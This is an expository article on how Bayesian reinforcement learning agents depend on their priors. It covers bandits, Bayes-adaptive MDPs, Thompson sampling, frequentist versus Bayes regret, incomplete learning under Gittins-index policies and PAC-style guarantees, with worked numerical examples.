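# Wrong Priors in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning: How Agents Depend on Their Priors and What Can Be Done

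## What does a Bayesian agent's prior do, and when is it wrong?

In Bayesian reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment it does not fully know and represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The distribution it starts with is its prior. As the agent makes observations, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior into a posterior, which it uses to choose its actions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), lists among the advantages of this approach that designers can build in what they already know, and that the posterior offers a principled way to balance exploration (acting to learn) against exploitation (taking the action that already looks best).

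Both attractions depend on the prior being reasonably accurate. In most of statistics, a poor prior does little harm beyond requiring some extra data. But a reinforcement learning agent partly chooses its own data, so a prior that undervalues an action can also keep the agent from trying it. The harm depends on how the agent picks actions, how long it has, and what is wrong with the prior.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

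The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of *K* arms and sees only that arm's reward. In a Bernoulli bandit, each arm pays 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the example of a website choosing banner ads, in which each ad is an arm and a click is a reward of 1. The website never finds out whether a visitor would have clicked on an ad it did not show.

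Playing an arm changes what the agent knows but nothing else. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state that the agent's actions can change. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A standard test case, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use throughout their survey's chapter on such problems, is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent a step to the right with probability 0.8 and throws it back to the start with probability 0.2; the other action has these odds reversed. Being thrown back always pays 2, while the far end of the chain pays 10, so the best policy is to keep heading right. An agent ignorant of the odds has to discover that. (A policy is any rule that picks actions from what the agent has observed so far.)

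There are two common ways to add up rewards that arrive over time. One is to fix a horizon, a number of rounds *T*, and count every reward in full. The other is to multiply a reward that comes *t* steps later by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to give up immediate reward for information it would use only much later.

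### Updating a success rate by hand

Write θ for whatever the agent does not know. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

that is, the prior weight of each θ times the probability it gave to what happened, rescaled so that the total is one. For a success rate the convenient prior is the Beta distribution, with density proportional to θ<sup>α−1</sup>(1−θ)<sup>β−1</sup>. A success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β. The mean is α/(α+β), and the distribution narrows as α+β grows.

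Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior, which spreads its weight evenly over all rates. Beta(1,3) is more sceptical and has a mean of 0.25. Here is one arm under each:

| Plays of the arm | Starting from Beta(1,1) | Mean | Starting from Beta(1,3) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | Beta(1,3) | 0.25 |
| 1 success | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | Beta(4,2) | 0.67 | Beta(4,4) | 0.50 |
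| 30 successes, 10 failures | Beta(31,11) | 0.74 | Beta(31,13) | 0.70 |

The two priors differ only by two imaginary failures, which is why α and β are called pseudo-counts. After forty real plays, the imaginary ones hardly matter. But their influence shrinks only if the agent plays the arm, because an arm's α and β don't change while the agent plays other arms.

### Planning with the belief as part of the state

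An agent that plans well should take into account that it will know more later. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), which Duff formulated in 2002, does this by adding the agent's belief *b*, its current distribution over θ, to the ordinary state *s*. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the subject, the best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s', b') \Big),$$

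where *b′* is the belief after Bayes' rule has absorbed the move from *s* to *s′*, and

$$P(s' \mid s,b,a) = \int b(\theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a;\theta)\, d\theta$$

is the transition probability averaged over the belief. In words: the value of a situation is the reward now plus the value of the next situation, and the next situation includes what the agent will have learned. (This form takes the reward function as known. For a bandit, where the payoffs are the unknown part, *R* becomes the expected payoff under the belief and the sum runs over payoffs.) Every quantity on the right can be computed from the prior, so an unknown MDP has turned into a known one that is far larger.

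A policy that attains this maximum is Bayes-optimal. As a two-round example without discounting, suppose the agent can play either the arm from the table, which it has not yet tried, or a second arm that pays with a known probability of 0.55. Playing the known arm twice yields 1.10 on average.

Under the uniform prior, trying the unknown arm in the first round has an expected reward of 0.5. A success raises the arm's mean to 0.67 and the agent stays with it; a failure lowers the mean to 0.33 and the agent switches to the known arm. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.11. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore tries the unknown arm, because the expected gain in the second round slightly exceeds the expected loss in the first. Under Beta(1,3), the trial has an expected reward of only 0.25, and even a success would raise the mean to only 0.40, so the agent would return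 to the known arm either way. The expected total is 0.80, so the Bayes-optimal policy does not try the unknown arm.

Both policies correctly solve the same equation. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) cautions that a Bayes-optimal policy is not necessarily optimal for the true MDP, only for an MDP drawn at the start from the agent's own belief.

Exact solutions are rare. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that an MDP with |S| states has |S|<sup>t</sup> situations reachable by step *t*, or almost ten million after ten steps in the five-state chain. The bandit with independent arms and geometric discounting is a well-known exception, because Gittins showed in 1979 that the agent can compute an index for each arm separately and play the arm with the highest index. According to *EUBRL* (2025), agents generally have to approximate elsewhere because the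 space of beliefs is too large to enumerate.

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, takes much less computation. On each round the agent draws one θ at random from the posterior, plays the arm that would be best if that θ were true, and updates. It therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. In an MDP the agent draws a whole MDP, solves it, and typically follows the solution for an episode before drawing again. This version is usually called posterior sampling. In the two-arm example, a Thompson sampler tries the unknown arm on the first round with probability 0.45 under the uniform prior and 0.09 under Beta(1,3).

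The Bayes-optimal policy considers both an action's immediate reward and how much the information gained from it will improve later decisions in the time remaining. Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the value of information and explores only because its random draws from the posterior vary. It may therefore try an arm when too little time is left to benefit from the result, or keep trying an arm that a Bayes-optimal policy would no longer choose.

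### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with an oracle that knows the environment and always plays the best arm. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, give the two standard versions. Let μ<sub>i</sub>(θ) be the mean reward of arm *i* in environment θ, and let *I<sub>t</sub>* be the arm that policy π plays on round *t*. The frequentist regret is

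$$R_T(\theta,\pi) = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_i \mu_i(\theta) - \mu_{I_t}(\theta) \Big).$$

Here θ is fixed, and the expectation covers only the luck of the rewards and any randomness in the policy. The Bayes regret averages this quantity over a prior *p*:

$$\bar{R}_T(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} R_T(\theta,\pi)\, p(\theta),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when θ is continuous. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, the Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the lowest Bayes regret under its own prior, since the oracle's average reward is the same whatever the agent does.

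An agent's Bayes regret can be very different from its frequentist regret. Suppose the unknown arm pays 0.8 of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent with the sceptical Beta(1,3) prior plays the 0.55 arm twice, for a frequentist regret of 0.50, while the agent with the uniform prior has a regret of only 0.05. If the unknown arm pays 0.1 of the time, the sceptical agent has no regret and the other has a regret of about 0.50. The sceptical agent's Bayes regret, which is averaged over its own prior, is only about 0.02 because Beta(1,3) gives little weight to the environments where the agent does badly.

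A Bayes-regret guarantee therefore assumes that the prior is right. Liu and Li point to the extreme case, a prior that puts all its weight on one environment. The agent always plays that environment's best arm, so its Bayes regret, which averages over that environment alone, is zero. If the true environment is a different one, where that arm earns 0.2 less per round than the best arm, the agent still loses 200 units of reward over a thousand rounds.

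Weaker guarantees also assume a correct prior, sometimes explicitly. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), which studies a method for choosing among several learning algorithms as it runs, lists access to a correct prior among the conditions of its analysis. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved that Thompson sampling picks a wrong arm at most twice as often, in expectation, as any other policy. Both error counts are averaged over arms drawn from the sampler's own prior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this bound for a particular set of arms.

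There is a crude bridge from one kind of regret to the other. Bayes regret is a weighted sum of terms that are never negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and for the true environment θ*

$$R_T(\theta^*,\pi) \le \frac{\bar{R}_T(\pi)}{p(\theta^*)}.$$

If the prior gives the true environment a weight of 0.01, the guarantee for that environment is a hundred times weaker than the Bayes-regret figure, and if the weight is zero, there is no guarantee.

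### Three ways for a prior to be wrong

People use "wrong prior" for at least three situations, and evidence about one of them often has little bearing on the others.

*Too little weight on the truth.* The agent's prior allows for the true environment but treats it as unlikely. An example is the sceptical agent whose arm in fact gives a reward 0.8 of the time. A prior that gives the true environment more than zero probability has a "grain of truth". (Under a continuous prior such as a Beta, every exact value has probability zero, so the weight near the true value is what matters.) Data can in principle correct this error, but the agent may stop collecting the data it needs, a problem called incomplete learning.

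A prior can be wrong about a population of tasks. The agent, or a series of copies of it, meets many environments drawn from a distribution *P*, but its prior is a different distribution *P′*. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) describe a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new user leaves. A grain of truth, meaning some prior probability on the true environment, helps such a site little because each user leaves before the data can outweigh the prior. The site's performance depends instead on how far *P′* is from *P*.

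Even a uniform prior, which rules out no value, can be wrong in this way. Russo and colleagues simulated three ads whose click rates were drawn from Beta(1,50), Beta(1,100) and Beta(1,200), so typical rates were 2 per cent or lower. The uniform prior has a mean click rate of 50 per cent. Thompson sampling learned more slowly and had higher regret with this prior than with the three distributions that generated the rates.

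In the two-round example, if the unknown arms in fact come from a uniform distribution, the sceptical agent's average regret is about 0.20, ten times the 0.02 it would calculate from its own prior. But an agent with the correct uniform prior would still have an average regret of about 0.19. Most of the 0.20 therefore comes from not knowing the arm, which affects any agent, and only the small remainder comes from the wrong prior. Isolating the effect of the prior requires comparing the agent with a better-informed Bayesian rather than with an oracle.

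A prior can also give the true environment no weight at all. An agent might consider only the success rates 0.2 and 0.5 when the real one is 0.8, or assume fixed rates when they drift. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood of the data, so a weight of zero stays zero no matter how much data the agent sees. This is called model misspecification, and how Thompson sampling behaves under it remains poorly understood, according to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026).

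### Wrong by what standard?

All three descriptions refer to either the true environment or the distribution that the tasks really come from, and the agent has neither. Without such an outside standard, it is hard to say what a wrong prior would be. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the solution of a BAMDP as the best course of action with respect to the agent's prior belief. That qualification matters because an agent with a different prior may judge the same plan to be worse than an alternative. For example, the agent with the uniform prior plans to try the unknown arm and keep it after a success. Under the sceptical agent's Beta(1,3) prior, that plan is worth 0.76, against 1.10 for playing safe, so the sceptical agent would conclude that the uniform prior is wrong.

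Subjective Bayesians accept this consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that they permit any coherent prior, which roughly means any prior whose probabilities are non-negative and add up as probabilities should. The traditional argument for coherence is about betting. Someone who gives 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation should be willing to pay 75 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if the claim is true, and 30 dollars for one that returns 100 if it is false. Together the bets cost 105 dollars and return 100 whether or not the claim is true. Beta(1,1) and Beta(1,3) are both coherent. So is a prior with all its weight on a single false environment, although Bayesians disagree about whether coherence should also forbid certainty about matters of fact.

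Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective school, went further and denied that objective probabilities exist. On that view, there is no true distribution for a prior to misestimate, and no observation can refute the prior. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti saw probabilities as instruments, expected people to reach them by rigorous inductive reasoning from all the information they had, and allowed that one might reasonably replace a probabilistic theory that was serving badly. Berkovitz therefore rejects the common reading that de Finetti's view lets people believe anything. Objective Bayesians hold that a prior should also be free from bias, which for many of them means spreading it evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. That principle has long been controversial, and its results depend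 heavily on what counts as a reason, as the uniform prior's poor performance on banner ads illustrates.

In reinforcement learning, the outside standard usually comes from whoever builds or studies the agent. A theorist fixes θ and computes the frequentist regret. A company can compare the prior with its records of earlier users. Russo and colleagues call a prior misspecified when it conflicts with the designer's understanding of the problem and "coherent" when it agrees. Philosophers use "coherent" in a different and less demanding sense. None of this contradicts the subjectivist, since the designer's judgement also depends on some body of information, just not the agent's. Outside a simulation, the designer's judgement can also be wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues observe that any prior someone chooses in practice at best approximates the environment where the agent will run.

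## Does experience correct a wrong prior?

An observer who only watches will usually recover from a bad prior, as long as the prior gives the truth some weight. Suppose a slot machine pays with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and someone else pulls the lever every round. The true rate is 0.7, but the observer initially gives it a probability of only 0.05. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7, so the observer favours the true rate once successes outnumber failures by four. This takes ten rounds on average, or about 42 if the prior probability is one in a million.

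David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, compares the true probability distribution *Q* over an endless stream of data with an observer's distribution *P*. If *P* gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under *Q*, then with probability one under *Q*, their forecasts for the entire future, given the data so far, become arbitrarily close. A prior with a grain of truth, meaning one that puts some positive weight *w* on *Q*, meets this condition because *P* then gives every event at least *w* times its true probability.

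A continuous prior doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because it gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.7, which the true process produces with probability one. Forecasts about the infinite future therefore never merge with the truth in the theorem's strong sense. Forecasts for the next round still converge on 0.7, which is enough for most decisions.

*The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the theorem as agreement among rational and "not too opinionated" agents who have enough common data. Reinforcement learning agents may not have common data, because two agents with different priors can choose different actions and so see different things.

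### Beliefs converge, but not always to the truth

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who offers a price to one customer after another and knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which one. It shows that, under any pricing policy, the weight the seller puts on the correct curve never falls on average. The seller's belief also converges with probability one, but not necessarily to certainty about which curve is correct.

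In one of their examples, a customer buys at price *x* with probability 1.4 − 0.9*x* under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3*x* under the second. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 under both curves, so a seller who always charges 1 learns nothing about which curve is correct.

A seller can arrive at that price by following a sensible-looking rule, which is to pick the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. Suppose the seller gives the second curve a probability of 2/3. The averaged demand curve is then 1 − 0.5*x*, and the best price for it is exactly 1. Charging 1 leaves the belief at 2/3, so the seller charges 1 again. Revenue is 0.50 per customer, although the best price under the first curve (about 0.78) would bring in 0.54 and the best under the second (about 1.33) would bring in 0.53. Harrison and colleagues found that sellers who use this short-sighted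 policy, variants of which companies commonly use, often stop learning too early.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the theorem applies to the observations the policy produces, and the seller does predict sales at a price of 1 correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee correct forecasts of sales at prices the seller doesn't charge, and the seller needs those forecasts to know whether to change the price.

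### An arm that the agent never tries

The seller's mistake was to ignore the future. An agent that plans perfectly can get stuck as well.

An agent chooses between two arms. The first gives a reward with a known probability of 0.5. The second gives a reward with probability 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and the agent's prior probability that it is good is *p*. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per round. We assume for now that a single pull reveals whether the second arm is good, which makes exploration as attractive as possible.

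The expected payoff of that pull is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is 0.2 − 0.4*p* less than the known arm offers. In return, with probability *p*, the agent discovers a good arm and gains 0.2 in every later round, which is worth 0.2γ/(1−γ) today. Trying the arm is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which rearranges to

$$p\left(0.4 + \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) > 0.2.$$

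With γ = 0.9 the bracket equals 2.2, so an agent with *p* below about 0.091 never tries the arm. With γ = 0.99 the bracket is 20.2 and the threshold falls to about 0.0099.

Suppose the agent has the prior of 0.05 from the slot-machine example and a discount factor of 0.9. If the second arm is good, the agent's expected discounted reward is 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5, compared with 7 for always playing the good arm. Its belief is still 0.05 after a million rounds because it never plays the second arm. The passive observer with the same prior needed ten rounds on average to correct its belief.

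Real pulls are less informative, since each yields only a success or a failure, and this raises the threshold. The best the agent can do is to play the uncertain arm until failures have outnumbered successes by some margin, then return to the known arm for good. Working out the best margin for each discount factor gives these figures:

| Discount factor γ | Lowest *p* worth a try if one pull reveals the truth | Lowest *p* worth a try with ordinary pulls | Chance of abandoning a good arm, starting from *p* = 0.5 |
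|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.23 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0043 | 0.27% |

The last column concerns an agent that does try the arm. Starting from even odds with γ = 0.9, it gives up as soon as failures lead by two. The chance that a good arm ever reaches that point is (3/7)<sup>2</sup>, or about 18 per cent. When the agent gives up, it still assigns a 16 per cent chance to the arm being good, but it expects to earn less by continuing to try the arm than by stopping. More patient agents give up later, when failures lead by four at γ = 0.99 and by seven at γ = 0.999.

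This is incomplete learning, and it can happen even with a correct prior. If half of all such arms are good, an even prior is correct, but the agent will still abandon some of the good ones. Two copies of the agent with the same prior, facing the same good arm, can end up playing different arms forever. A wrong prior can make the problem much worse. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts from *p* = 0.3 abandons the arm the first time failures lead by one, which happens to a good arm 43 per cent of the time. An agent that starts below 0.23 misses every good arm.

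### Incomplete learning under the optimal policy

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models a seller who does not know the demand for its product. As Harrison and colleagues describe the setup, the seller chooses from a finite set of prices, has an infinite horizon and discounts future profit. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn everything about demand.

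Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the opportunity cost of experimenting and recast the problem with two customers who arrive in sequence. Each values the product at 1 with an unknown probability λ and otherwise at some lower amount, say 0.6. Everyone accepts a price of 0.6, so that price reveals nothing about λ. For a seller with a uniform prior over λ, charging 0.6 twice earns 1.20, while charging 1 first and then adjusting earns an expected 1.13. The seller therefore charges 0.6 both times, even if λ is 0.9 and charging 1 both times would have earned 1.80 on average.

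Incomplete learning can also occur when the seller chooses from a continuum of prices rather than a finite list. Harrison and colleagues report that McLennan (1984) studied this case with two possible linear demand curves and found parameters for which the optimal discounted policy has a positive probability of incomplete learning.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof for discounted multi-armed bandits in general. According to Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, it extends Rothschild's result for two arms with success-or-failure rewards. It also extends a theorem by Banks and Sundaram that allowed general rewards but required priors with finite support, meaning that the agent considers only finitely many possibilities. Brezzi and Lai's setting has these features:

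- Each arm's rewards come from a fixed but unknown distribution, which past play does not change.
- The arms are independent, so playing one does not change the agent's beliefs about the others.
- The horizon is infinite, and the agent discounts future rewards by a constant factor below one.
- The agent updates by Bayes' rule and follows the optimal strategy, which plays the arm with the highest Gittins index.

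Under these conditions, the agent has a positive probability of never settling on the best arm. The theorem doesn't give the size of that probability, which ranges from tiny to substantial in the table.

The Gittins index helps explain why this happens. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) defines it for costs. For rewards, it is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that an agent can get by playing an arm and choosing when to stop. A known arm that pays 0.5 has an index of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the uncertain arm in the example has the same index when *p* is about 0.23. An arm's index changes only when the agent plays it, so if an unlucky start drops the best arm's index below a level that an inferior arm's index never falls to, the agent never plays the best arm again.

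The theorem depends on discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that the Gittins rule leads to complete learning without discounting, so Jacko lists the idea that the rule leads to incomplete learning among the "myths" about bandits. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2019) studies agents choosing which set of tools to use. It shows that as the discount factor approaches one, the value of the optimal strategy approaches what an agent that knew the truth would earn. This result assumes a prior with finitely many hypotheses, one of them true.

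But an agent with only a few rounds gains little from dropping the discount. If it has *T* rounds and weights them equally, a pull that reveals the truth is worth making only if *p* exceeds 1/(*T*+1). With ten rounds, this threshold is 0.091, the same as with γ = 0.9 and no time limit.

Whether the agent learns the truth also depends on whether the arms are independent. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2009) studies arms whose mean rewards are known linear functions of a single unknown number. If every arm's reward depends on that number, every policy learns it, and the optimal policy settles on the best arm with probability one, even if the agent discounts future rewards. Adding an arm whose reward does not depend on the number generally makes learning incomplete again. The known arm in the worked example is of this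 kind, and so is the price of 0.6. Whether experience corrects a prior therefore depends heavily on whether the agent has an option that teaches it nothing but seems good enough to keep choosing.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

One reply is that nothing has gone wrong. Francetich and Kreps write that an agent facing independent arms may "optimally" settle for one that is objectively worse, as long as it discounts the future. Take the agent with *p* = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, and again suppose that one pull would reveal the truth. By the agent's own estimate, the pull would lose 0.2 with probability 0.95 and gain 2 with probability 0.05, for an expected loss of 0.09. An agent that maximizes expected reward would therefore not pull.

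This is a good answer to the charge that the agent is irrational or has planned badly, and it undercuts the assumption that a good agent must always find the best arm in the end. Francetich and Kreps point out that the optimal discounted strategy has infinite expected regret if one adds up losses forever without discounting, yet no other strategy has a higher discounted value under the agent's prior. In their simulations, Thompson sampling and a rule based on optimistic estimates, which both perform well in the long run, could earn less discounted reward than rules that accounted more carefully for the reward lost by exploring.

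The reply takes the discount factor as given, though. If a designer chose 0.9 for convenience but cares equally about each of the next thousand rounds, then ignoring a good arm loses 200 units of reward, and pulling the arm once to find out whether it is good would have been worthwhile for any *p* above about 0.001.

It also takes the prior as given, which is the more serious gap. The expected loss of 0.09 is calculated from the prior of 0.05, whose accuracy is in question. Suppose half of all such arms are good. With ordinary pulls and γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent with the correct prior of 0.5 earns 5.53 per task on average, while the agent with the prior of 0.05 earns 5. That agent cannot detect the shortfall because it plays only the known arm, which gives a reward half the time, as predicted.

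A grain of truth also doesn't make the agent's own risk estimates reliable. Francetich and Kreps note that if the prior gives the true hypothesis positive weight, whatever the agent is certain will happen does happen with probability one. Nothing similar holds for events that the agent considers merely unlikely. The agent puts the chance of passing up a good arm at 5 per cent, but when the arm is good, the agent always passes it up.

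## How well does Bayes-optimal exploration do in the environment it actually meets?

A Bayes-optimal agent can ignore a better arm forever, as the known-arm example showed. One theorem implies that Bayesian exploration can go on failing without limit in some environments, while another shows that its regret is of the lowest order that any generally reliable algorithm can reach. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how far ahead the agent looks and how confident its prior is.

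### PAC-MDP and PAC-BAMDP

Theorists often ask for behaviour that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, in every MDP and with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy *A<sub>t</sub>* that it follows at step *t* satisfies

$$V_H^{A_t}(s_t) \ge V_H^*(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

on all but a limited number of steps. Here *V<sub>H</sub>* is the expected reward over the next *H* steps in the true MDP, and the star marks the best policy for that MDP. The number of exceptions may grow only polynomially in the numbers of states and actions, *H*, 1/ε and 1/δ. They can come at any time, for instance when an agent that has long acted well reaches an unfamiliar state. The comparison starts from the agent's current state, so reward that an earlier mistake has put out of reach doesn't count against it.

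Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, introduced a different standard, which Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, named PAC-BAMDP. The inequality has the same form,

$$\mathbb{V}^{A_t}(s_t, b_t) \ge \mathbb{V}^*(s_t, b_t) - \varepsilon,$$

but both values are now averages over possible MDPs, weighted by the agent's current belief *b<sub>t</sub>*. The benchmark is the Bayes-optimal policy for that belief. Araya-López and colleagues explain that the two standards make allowance for different difficulties. No agent can learn the true MDP exactly from finite data, so PAC-MDP allows some error. The Bayes-optimal policy requires no knowledge that the agent lacks, but it is too expensive to compute, so PAC-BAMDP allows for shortcuts in the computation.

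Kolter and Ng's own shortcut is an algorithm called Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). At each step it solves an ordinary MDP with the transition probabilities averaged over the current belief, after adding a bonus of

$$\frac{\beta}{1+n}$$

to the reward for each action in each state. The count *n* includes both the agent's real tries of that action and the prior's pseudo-counts. BEB doesn't plan for changes in its belief, and the bonus stands in for the value of what it would learn.

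Their Theorem 1 sets β = 2*H*² and takes rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, BEB is then within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

$$O\left(\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

steps, where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. The standard PAC-MDP bounds at the time were of order |*S*|²|*A*|*H*⁶/ε³, ignoring logarithms. Kolter and Ng attribute the smaller number to the easier target: the agent needn't learn how the MDP really works, only concentrate its posterior enough that more data would hardly change its plans. Araya-López and colleagues later reported errors in the proof, which they considered fixable after discussing them with Kolter and Ng, and proved a similar theorem for an algorithm of their own, BOLT, with discounting and no time limit.

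A concentrated posterior may still be wrong. In Theorem 1, the agent stops updating its belief about an action once the count *n* exceeds 4*H*³/ε, which is 864 for *H* = 6 and ε = 1. If the prior starts with more pseudo-counts than that for every action, the agent never learns, but it still satisfies the PAC-BAMDP standard whatever the true MDP is.

### A bonus that shrinks too fast

Kolter and Ng compare BEB with MBIE-EB, a PAC-MDP algorithm whose bonus, β/√*n*, shrinks much more slowly. Their Theorem 2 shows that for any algorithm whose bonus is at most β/*n<sup>p</sup>* with *p* > 1/2, there is an MDP and a fixed loss ε₀ such that, with probability above 0.15, the algorithm falls short of the best policy by more than ε₀ on an unbounded number of steps. BEB has *p* = 1, so it is not PAC-MDP.

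The proof uses two arms. The first pays 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent doesn't know, and the second pays a known, fixed 3/4 − ε₀. After *n* plays, the first arm's observed average typically misses the true rate by about 0.43/√*n*. The bonus shrinks faster than this, so it eventually becomes too small to make up for an unlucky run. Kolter and Ng use Slud's inequality, a lower bound on the chance of large deviations, to show that the average plus the bonus falls short of 3/4 by more than β/*n<sup>p</sup>* with probability at least

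$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{8\beta}{\sqrt{3}\, n^{p-1/2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Once *n* is large enough for the fraction to equal 1, this probability is about 0.159. Setting ε₀ to the value of β/*n<sup>p</sup>* at that point completes the construction. An agent with such a shortfall ranks the first arm below the second, switches and, as in the known-arm example, never switches back.

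For BEB with β = 2.5, the value that did best in Kolter and Ng's simulations, the switch happens by the 134th play and ε₀ is about 0.019. Over ten thousand rounds, the agent loses roughly 185 units of reward out of 7,500. Kolter and Ng call the setting fairly extreme and the loss relatively small.

They also conclude that Bayesian exploration itself is not PAC-MDP, arguing briefly that an agent that maximizes reward over a finite horizon gains nothing from exploration that can't increase its reward within that horizon. Theorem 2 doesn't directly cover a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent plans ahead and has no bonus, but a lemma from the proof of Theorem 1 supplies most of the missing argument. The lemma shows that BEB with β = 2*H*² never estimates a value below the Bayes-optimal one. Suppose BEB chooses the known arm even after adding the bonus to the other. Its estimate then equals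 the known arm's total reward over *H* rounds. The Bayes-optimal value can't be higher, so a Bayes-optimal agent looking *H* rounds ahead also plays the known arm. It observes nothing new, so it makes the same choice in the next round.

This argument holds only for an agent that plans *H* rounds ahead at every step, however long it has been running. The gap between the arms is tiny, at 3/(128*H*²), or 0.00065 for *H* = 6. The loss over any *H* rounds is negligible, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. The total loss becomes large only because the agent runs for far more than *H* rounds.

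An algorithm can use a posterior and still have a PAC-MDP guarantee. Araya-López and colleagues cite BOSS, which draws several MDPs from the posterior and merges them into one optimistic model. BOSS is PAC-MDP because it explores more than a Bayes-optimal agent would.

### Logarithmic regret over a long, known horizon

Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, reached a much more favourable result. Rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the agent knows from the start that it has *T* rounds, all weighted equally. In each round it plays the arm with the highest Gittins index, computed over the remaining rounds without the usual discounting.

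The prior is flat, meaning that it is the limit of Gaussian priors with ever larger variance, so the agent begins by playing each arm once. Write Δ<sub>i</sub> for the difference in mean reward between arm *i* and the best arm. Lattimore proved that there is a constant *c*, the same for every bandit of this kind, with

$$R_T \le c \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \left( \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + \Delta_i \right).$$

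This bound on frequentist regret has the same form as the bound for UCB, a standard non-Bayesian algorithm that plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. No strategy that keeps its regret low for all means can achieve a lower order of regret as *T* grows.

With a finite horizon and no discounting, the index strategy is not quite Bayes-optimal. Lattimore gives a two-round example in which it picks an arm that is suboptimal under its own prior. But for two arms, the regret guarantee also holds for the Bayes-optimal policy. The proof shows that this policy never plays an arm whose upper confidence bound is below the other arm's index, so the rest of the analysis still applies. In simulations with two arms and 2,000 rounds, the two strategies behaved almost identically.

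### Why the theorems don't conflict

Lattimore's agent plans to the end of its life, while Kolter and Ng's plans *H* steps ahead and lives indefinitely. Lattimore's formula for the index shows how much this matters. Under the flat prior, the index of an arm after *n* plays exceeds its observed average by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log B},$$

where *B* grows with the number of rounds left and shrinks with *n*. While many rounds remain, this implicit bonus falls at close to 1/√*n*, the rate at which Theorem 2 no longer applies.

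If an agent has played an arm 100 times, the arm's average reward has a standard error of 0.10. With 10,000 rounds left, Lattimore's approximation gives a bonus of 0.22, enough to offset an average that is two standard errors too low. The bonus falls to 0.10 with 1,000 rounds left and to zero with 100. An agent that always plans only 100 rounds ahead would therefore have almost no reason to return to this arm, even if it were going to run for a million more rounds.

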